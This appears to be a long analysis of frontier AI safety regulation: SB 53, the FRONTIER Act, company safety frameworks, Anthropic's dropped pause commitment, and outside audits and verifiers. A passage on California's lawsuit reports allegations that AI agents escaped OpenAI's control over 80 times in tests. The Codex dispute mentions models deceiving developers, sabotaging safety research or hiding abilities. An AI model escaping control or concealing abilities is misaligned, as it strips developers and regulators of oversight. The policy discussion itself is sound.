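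Under ARI's especially strict rule for disputes, a developer that disagreed with the regulator about whether a safeguard was adequate would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the disagreement. Larkfield's model scored 9 per cent against a limit of 10, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, so Larkfield would have to wait while it and the regulator argued about the result. The rule protects the public when the evidence is unclear, but it also gives considerable power to an official who wants to delay a model for political reasons.

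The regulator could never lower the level of safety set in an earlier cycle. ARI wants this rule because companies can now revise their own commitments whenever they like. But a regulator can make mistakes. It might require filters that block 99 per cent of harmful requests, then discover that they also block legitimate security researchers and that monitoring suspicious accounts works better. ARI would allow a change of method if the public remained at least as safe. To show that, the regulator would have to compare the risk under the two methods, and it would find small probabilities as hard to measure as an assessor under the FRONTIER Act would.

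ARI's blueprint does not state how much risk may remain under an adequate framework either. It has the regulator decide. The benefit is that an official with no stake in the release would make the judgement in public, and the same judgement would apply to every developer.

The SAFE AI draft would subject models to government safety standards. Representative Jacobs described the bill as a floor that states could build on, designed to adapt as the technology changes "so Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs).

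Support for binding standards set by government instead of AI companies extends well beyond AI safety groups. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies were among the groups that asked for such standards in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each level. The agencies would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The scheme is modeled on how the US government classifies nuclear hazards and biological laboratories. For example, a laboratory that works with Ebola virus needs the highest level of containment, without anyone first calculating its probability of a leak.

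For AI, a hazard scale would avoid much of the arithmetic that makes the FRONTIER test fragile. The agencies might decide that any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs identity checks for users who want that ability and strong protection against theft. An examiner would then only have to establish what the model can do, which is hard but far easier than estimating the chance of a pandemic. The agencies would still have to judge which safeguards suit each level, and six months is a short time for that when the measurement methods are new.

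### Whether fixed standards would go out of date

King's main argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it leaves technical standards out of the statute. He expects that criteria written for today's models will at best have the wrong numbers later, and at worst no longer apply. Even the focus on models might become a mistake, because much of the danger could come from how customers adapt a model or connect it to other systems. Under the Act, the licensed assessors could change their methods without waiting for Congress. King traces the idea to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

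King is right about statutes. If Congress had written a law in 2023 requiring developers to pass the best tests available then, companies would now be spending time on tests that reveal little about their current models. A single national standard could also lead every company to make the same mistake, a risk King does not discuss. When companies choose their own methods, one of them may notice a danger the others have missed.

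The argument is much weaker against ARI's blueprint and the hazard scale, because both would let a regulator set and revise technical standards instead of fixing them in the statute. Agencies often take more than a year to consult on a rule and issue it, though, so some standards would still lag behind the models. To address this, ARI proposes an emergency power for dangers that the standards do not cover.

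Supporters of flexibility have a harder time defending the firm's control over its own test. A company that sets its own threshold can see roughly how its next model will perform before deciding what counts as dangerous. Even in good faith, it could choose a number that the model will pass, since its staff have spent months on the model and its investors expect a release. ARI complains that the leading developers have already loosened or worked around their own commitments. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem for the largest companies by bringing in an outside judge, but the judge would apply a test on which two honest assessors can reach opposite answers.

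King himself proposes that the Commerce Department designate and update a set of authoritative benchmarks. A model that scored high enough on any one of them would count as a frontier model even if it fell below the compute threshold. If officials can choose benchmarks that show which models might cause a catastrophe, they should also be able to set some minimum safeguards for those models.

Regulators could start by setting limits in areas where measurement is already fairly good. They could specify what kind of attacker a developer's security must stop, or how often outside testers may get past a filter. They could require developers to justify their own criteria for loss of control, as the EU does, until researchers have better tests. Companies would still choose how to meet the standards, but would no longer set the limits in areas where an official can already check the result.

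## Publishing the plan, changing it and keeping to it

SB 53 requires a large developer in California to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework (text in AGORA). Twelve companies had already published one voluntarily, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the new duty is to carry it out. A company that ignored its own policy used to risk mainly bad press, but now the state's Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty.

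"Implement" and "comply with" cover different failures. The framework of Larkfield, the invented developer, gives release decisions to a chief risk officer. Larkfield would fail to implement the framework if it never appointed the officer, and would fail to comply with it if it appointed her but then released a model without asking her.

A company's duty to follow its framework is only as strong as the promises in it, and the company controls those promises. It may word the framework loosely, change it at any time and withhold parts of it from the public.

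### What a developer may withhold

A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. It must also keep the full text for five years.

Larkfield could reasonably withhold the layout of the networks it uses to test its models' hacking ability, because a future model might learn the layout from the internet and score well without being any better at hacking. It would struggle to justify withholding its 10 per cent limit, since the number is of no use to an attacker. But SB 53 does not require any official to approve redactions, so the company decides what to redact, and its decision is often final. "Trade secrets" is the loosest ground for redaction, because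 a company could claim that most of its testing methods are commercially valuable. Under the five-year rule, an investigator can at least demand the original later.

### Changing the plan

In California, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can decide that nothing needs to change, and it doesn't have to publish the review. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York has much the same rules, as Gluck shows. In California, the developer doesn't need anyone to accept its justification, and no official can refuse the change.

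The 30 days run from the change itself, so a company can follow a new plan for weeks before the public sees it. Suppose Larkfield's next model succeeds in 25 per cent of its attacks. On 1 March the company raises its limit from 10 per cent to 40, and the next day it releases the model without extra safeguards. It publishes the new framework on 30 March, with a paragraph justifying the change by reference to competition.

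Other parts of the act narrow the gap. Larkfield must publish a transparency report by the day of release that summarises what it did to fulfil its framework, and it must not mislead readers. The Attorney General could also argue that the published version of the framework binds the company until it publishes another. The act doesn't settle that point, but the legislature could, by providing that a change that weakens a safeguard takes effect only when it is published.

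The act also leaves "material" undefined. Removing a threshold would surely count as a material change. A company might claim that changing "we will" to "we may" in one sentence does not, although that edit can release it from a promise just as completely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change to any safety framework so far on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

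The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the policy with earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if rivals lacked similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
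| Security against theft by hostile states | Company commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold; Anthropic will pursue its own published safety goals |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In place | Kept, whatever rivals do |
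| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Williams and Freund first disliked the update but came to see it more favourably, largely because of the new reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. But they point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside reviewer checks whether the redactions change a report's conclusions, but only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

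Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

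Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund report another reason for the change, which was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause.

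The argument about rivals is the strongest of these, because a promise to pause alone becomes harder to keep the more a developer stands to lose by falling behind. Law could solve that problem by binding every developer at once. The uncertainty about tests could equally support more caution, and Anthropic did apply its stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model needed them.

People disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic commented on the LessWrong copy of the post that employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow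 the company closely believe it broke its word.

The text of the old policy supports Karnofsky more than its reputation did. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

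### What SB 53 could have prevented

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pause, and the act's rules on amendment probably did not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The act requires each developer to publish "a" framework, and Anthropic had already published a separate one in December 2025, when it announced that the scaling policy would remain voluntary. The scaling policy arguably also fits the act's definition of a framework, though, since that covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

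Suppose the scaling policy had been the framework that the act required. Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, and it published both on the same day. No official could have rejected those reasons as inadequate. If Anthropic had kept the old text and gone ahead without the safeguards, it might have relied on the footnote about rivals, because the act gives effect to a framework's exceptions as well as its promises.

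The act would have helped in a narrower case. If Anthropic had left the pause in its statutory framework and gone ahead anyway when no exception applied, the Attorney General could have sued. The ban on false statements is broader and covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. A company that secretly decided not to honour a pause but kept advertising it would risk breaking the ban.

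Anthropic wrote that the act ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is broadly true of commitments in a statutory framework, but a company can still abandon them openly. If the policy is voluntary, the company may not have to announce the change unless silence would mislead people.

The law may also have preserved Anthropic's coverage of some risks. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the company's policy left out radiological and nuclear risks, along with the earlier policy's references to cyber operations. The compliance framework Anthropic published in December covers all three. They all fall at least partly within California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company could not safely leave them out of its legal document, though it still decides how much to promise about them.

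### The frameworks published in the first year

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026, nearly five months after the act took effect.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had listed the voluntary frameworks in use shortly before. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five developers below had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026.

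| Developer | Voluntary framework in late 2025 | Change by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Separate compliance framework; scaling policy rewritten |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Separate governance framework for California and the EU |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Published or updated a fuller framework |
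| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Published or updated a fuller framework |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Published or updated a fuller framework |

The new documents seem to have given existing practices legal force more than they introduced new ones. Anthropic described much of its compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, according to AESOP Academy (2026), but that subject comes from the EU's Code, not SB 53. Companies were preparing for both sets of rules at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to California's law.

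The institute concluded that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. SaferAI's researchers had found similar faults in the voluntary frameworks of 2025. California has not yet decided how much detail it wants in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, lists this among the choices the state faces at the start of implementation.

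### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

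OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at the High cyber risk level, to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

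OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had set out its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that it relied on substitute tests. Midas answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

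OpenAI complied with the law if it only explained what its rule had always meant. If it changed the rule, it had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification, and the release itself may have been a breach. A court would have to decide what the original wording required, which is unclear from the public evidence. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

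Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The case also shows how a company can benefit from its own poor drafting. If the rule had been precise, everyone would have known on the day of release whether OpenAI needed the safeguards.

### Whether developers have kept their commitments

Arguing for federal standards, ARI claimed that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years. It did not name the developers or the episodes. If it meant Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the evidence differs for each.

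Anthropic walked back a commitment. Its announcement describes the restructuring, and Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause. The change was smaller than it looked because the old commitment already had an exception. The company also did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The charge that OpenAI worked around a commitment is plausible, but it rests on Midas's reading of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rejects that reading. OpenAI has admitted that the wording was ambiguous, so whichever side is right, the framework did not give a clear instruction when one was needed.

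The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind. The edits that SaferAI's researchers recorded make its framework harder to enforce, but they don't show that the company broke a promise or released a model that the earlier version of the framework would have held back. ARI's claim is therefore sound for one developer and arguable for another, but it needs a specific example for Google DeepMind.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

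California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued on 16 November, though apparently under older laws.

California alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also alleges that agents slipped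 out of OpenAI's control on more than 80 occasions in tests, a figure it says the company itself gave to Bonta's staff.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

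News accounts of the case do not mention a claim under SB 53's penalty clause, possibly because OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases" and the state might struggle to prove a breach. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

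SB 53 adds to the duties in other statutes, so the older laws still apply. But if the state's best case over the year's most serious incident does not rely on the developer's framework, then the developer committed to too little in it about internal testing.

### The reward for vague wording

The strongest objection to legally binding a company to its own framework is that the company will promise very little. Suppose Larkfield promised to release its model only after outside testers had failed 300 times to get past the filters, but an engineer miscounted and the company released it after 290. Larkfield would have broken its framework and therefore the law. Its rival, which promised only "appropriate safeguards" and ran no such test, would have complied, though its model might be far more dangerous.

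Companies have reasons besides the law to word their plans vaguely. Google DeepMind and xAI had already loosened their frameworks by September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. A company that competes with others wants to keep its options open whether or not it has a legal duty. Still, a penalty for breaking promises adds to the pressure to be vague.

A company can also respond by keeping its bolder promises in a document that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and meets its legal duty with a separate compliance framework. The public benefits from seeing the goals, and Anthropic might not have published them if a court could enforce them. But customers who read both documents may not realise which promises the state can enforce.

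SB 53's supporters can point to three safeguards, some of which work better than others. The first is a minimum standard for the plan's content. California's list of topics hardly provides one, but federal regulations under the FRONTIER Act could.

The second is liability for false statements. It covers claims a developer makes outside its framework, so a company whose framework promises weak safeguards cannot advertise strong ones unless it has them. It does much less about vagueness inside the framework, because a statement like "we apply appropriate safeguards" is hard to prove false. The act also excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also helps a company that adopts a convenient reading of an unclear rule.

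Whistleblower protection is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend entirely on the framework. A protected employee may report a violation of the act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has fully followed its framework. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

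If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who discovered the danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Gluck notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

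Unless employees report it, the state has little chance of learning that a company has broken a promise about its internal work. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits that description, since a watchdog raised it by comparing two public documents. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employee reports, due on 1 January 2027, should give some idea of whether staff are reporting concerns.

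## Who checks the plan

California does not require anyone outside a developer to check whether the developer follows its safety framework. Illinois and most of the federal proposals would require an outside check, but they differ on who the reviewer works for and what the reviewer must find out.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In a compliance audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer followed its own plan. An auditor at Larkfield, the invented developer, would look for the logs of 200 attacks on the test networks, the records of 300 failed attempts to get past the filters, and the chief risk officer's signature on the release decision. If these were all in order, Larkfield would pass, even if its plan allowed the model to succeed in 80 per cent of its attacks, because the auditor has no reason to ask whether that limit is sensible.

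In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the plan would reduce risk enough if the developer followed it. A developer that fully follows a poor plan can pass a compliance audit but fail this assessment. The assessor would ask why Larkfield chose its limit, whether the ten test networks resemble those of real power companies, and whether the filters would stop attackers more skilled than the testers.

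King compares the two jobs to marking an essay. A glance is enough to see that a student has answered the question, while judging the argument takes real work. Compliance audits are harder than this comparison suggests. An auditor has to reconstruct months of decisions if the plan is detailed, or decide what the plan means if it is vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have questioned the internal experts OpenAI relied on, but would still have had to interpret a rule that OpenAI itself called ambiguous.

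### What each government requires

Of the three states with planning laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers (2026), but the planning duties and yearly compliance audits begin in 2028.

New York relies on public bodies instead. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act, and large developers must register with it through an online portal by 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul has also launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its staff may well conclude that a framework is weak, but DIGIT would probably need a new rule to require the developer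 to change it, because the amended act lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

California's legislators have dealt with auditors separately from SB 53, in AB 1405 and SB 813. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Neither version would have required developers to hire an auditor.

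The European AI Office can question the frameworks and reports that companies send it, and the EU's AI Act also lets it demand further documents. If these don't settle whether a company has complied, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Code also asks companies to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

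The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended. Because each company designs its own controls, the auditor's review is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment.

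At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is any standard to audit against. The White House announced the hiring deadline only four weeks ahead, which favours audit firms the companies already know.

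Some members of Congress want government staff to do the checking, as they would under the SAFE AI draft. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer favours compulsory government review of the most advanced models. He thinks third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter citing the Washington Examiner.

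| Law or proposal | Outside check | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Review of frameworks | DIGIT and the Binghamton centre |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Independent auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Review of frameworks and reports; tests of models if needed | European AI Office |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Audit of the company's own controls | External auditor hired by the company |
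| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy assessment for very large developers | Hired auditor; licensed verification organisation |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Periodic evaluation of the developer and its models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing, and audits before release | Government and independent experts |
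| SAFE AI draft | Evaluation inside the company | Government evaluators |

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act, in the version the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, clearly separates the two checks. It would require every large developer to hire a compliance auditor each year. Neither firm could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

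The auditor could see unredacted documents, question staff and examine systems, though the developer could make her read sensitive papers on its premises and take no notes away. She would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any important departure from it. She would also have to judge whether the senior staff responsible for the plan had real power to carry it out. The developer would publish a summary of her findings and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days.

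### Licensed verification, step by step

A very large developer would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organisation (a "verifier"). Suppose Larkfield has grown into this tier and Congress passes the bill unchanged in March 2027.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have until September to write the licensing rules. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe corrections and follow them up, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk.

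Larkfield would have one year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If that licence were granted in January 2028, Larkfield would have until January 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

Once hired, the verifier could examine Larkfield's systems and unredacted records and interview its staff. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this access as available "at any time". The verifier's work would cover both the models Larkfield sells and those that only its staff use. The verifier could subcontract specialised work, such as biology tests, but would remain responsible for the result. If Larkfield withheld anything, the verifier would have to disclose in its report any important limit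 this placed on its work.

The verifier would report at least every six months. Suppose that on 1 March it concludes that Larkfield adds safeguards too late and should lower its limit from 10 per cent to 5. The following would then happen:

1. The verifier sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary on the same day, so Larkfield cannot keep the findings from the regulator.
2. By 15 March, Larkfield tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendation.
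3. Within seven days of that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
4. By 31 March, Larkfield sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary of the original report, with a redacted copy. State and federal attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seem too broad.

Larkfield could still refuse to lower its limit. The bill would penalise a developer for denying the verifier access, failing to respond or misleading the regulator, but not for openly rejecting the advice. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and an Under Secretary might use that phrase to make some recommendations compulsory. But the phrase could equally refer to corrections by the verifier, because the same clause goes on to mention the verifier losing its licence.

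The process does not require Larkfield to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. If it released one in April, the next regular report might not come until September. The bill partly addresses this delay by requiring the verifier to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer holds. A finding of imminent danger would have to reach the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment, for example after a serious incident.

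The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified failed the bill's risk test. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception is fair, since a verifier cannot force a developer to act. But it gives verifiers a reason to recommend every correction they can think of, and developers could overlook the few that matter.

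### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under it, large developers would hire an outside firm each year to audit their compliance with their frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that develops tests for advanced AI, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Private organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess matters such as internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI.

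Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In a line-by-line review with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) objects that this check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work.

Suppose CAISI has enough staff to evaluate only one model at a time, and each evaluation takes 30 days and is due within 45. If three companies submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes one evaluation on time, and the other two companies may release their models before their evaluations are finished. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

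OpenAI, however, wants developers to remain responsible for their own releases and doesn't want a single institution to control them all. Without a deadline, an underfunded agency could hold up a useful model indefinitely. The blueprint would also make evaluation compulsory only after CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the process is a legitimate aim, but she doesn't think it outweighs catastrophic risks, because neither disclosure nor later liability can undo a catastrophe. Her extension would deal with the overload without giving CAISI a veto, and it is a better default than OpenAI's.

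### Who pays the checker

Under both the blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay the people who check them. Anthropic's AEGIS draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to Channel NewsAsia. The FRONTIER Act expressly bans payment that depends on the outcome only for compliance auditors, and leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary.

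A fixed fee does not solve the problem, because the developer also decides who gets next year's contract. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared them, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and a typical verifier would lose more than half its business if one client left. Few verifiers could criticise a client harshly without considering that risk.

The usual reply is that competition will keep verifiers honest. King argues that no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of one that does biased or shoddy work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom promised that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

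But competition for developers' business mainly rewards verifiers for giving developers what they want, which includes speed, a low price and perhaps a lenient verdict. The threat of losing their licence would have to be what makes verifiers strict. That threat is real but distant, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier might work for years before anyone could show that it was wrong.

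The FRONTIER Act would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a practical purpose, since few firms would do this work if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But it leaves verifiers much less accountable for real-world outcomes than Freedman suggests.

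Khan mentions two standard remedies: changing auditors regularly and having someone other than the developer choose them. Congress could combine the second with a common fund. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and a similar fee could pay for assessments. Developers would still bear the cost, but a verifier would no longer have to please them to get its next contract. The coalition letter that ARI published in September demanded compulsory, independent audits but did not specify who should pay for them, although who pays largely determines how independent the audits are.

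### Who is qualified

Most people who know how to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that outside auditors lack the data and computing power that companies control. A right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers, helps auditors get data but does not create more experts. Khan concludes that there is no meaningful pool of qualified auditors.

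King expects a licensed market to create one by attracting former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. That is plausible if the work pays well. But an engineer who left OpenAI last year may still own shares in it or hope to go back, so conflict-of-interest rules would need to cover the verifier's individual staff as well as the firm. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to audit the independence of their own personnel and leaders.

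OpenAI proposes that CAISI address the shortage by giving grants to new assessment organisations. Khan thinks such support is probably necessary, but she questions whether the assessors should be private. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine. She argues that government staff could assess frontier developers directly because there are only about five of them. A government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, and it could also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

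But a government team would have to recruit from the same small pool and would usually pay less. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects scarce experts to strain that budget more than computing costs. She also warns that hiring from AI companies would require cooling-off periods and rules on when staff must stand aside. She accepts that a mix of public and private assessors may be reasonable if developers release many more versions and use more models internally.

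A government evaluator may be independent of developers but not of politics. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models without a published standard, and an evaluator who answers to the same officials could face pressure to justify a decision already made. In a mixed system, government staff could test for weapons and cyber risks, where they have information that nobody else does, while private firms checked security and internal controls. This would make it harder to justify a decision after the fact, provided the private firms did not depend on developers for their contracts.

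### What the checkers can measure

Even well-paid, independent experts have no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, according to Khan, although the blueprint treats both as central. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with help from developers, who would also supply many of the measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

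She would let the companies take part, since they have much of the expertise, but she would publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and leave the final decision to the public body. Those safeguards would make it harder for a company to choose a test that its own models were sure to pass.

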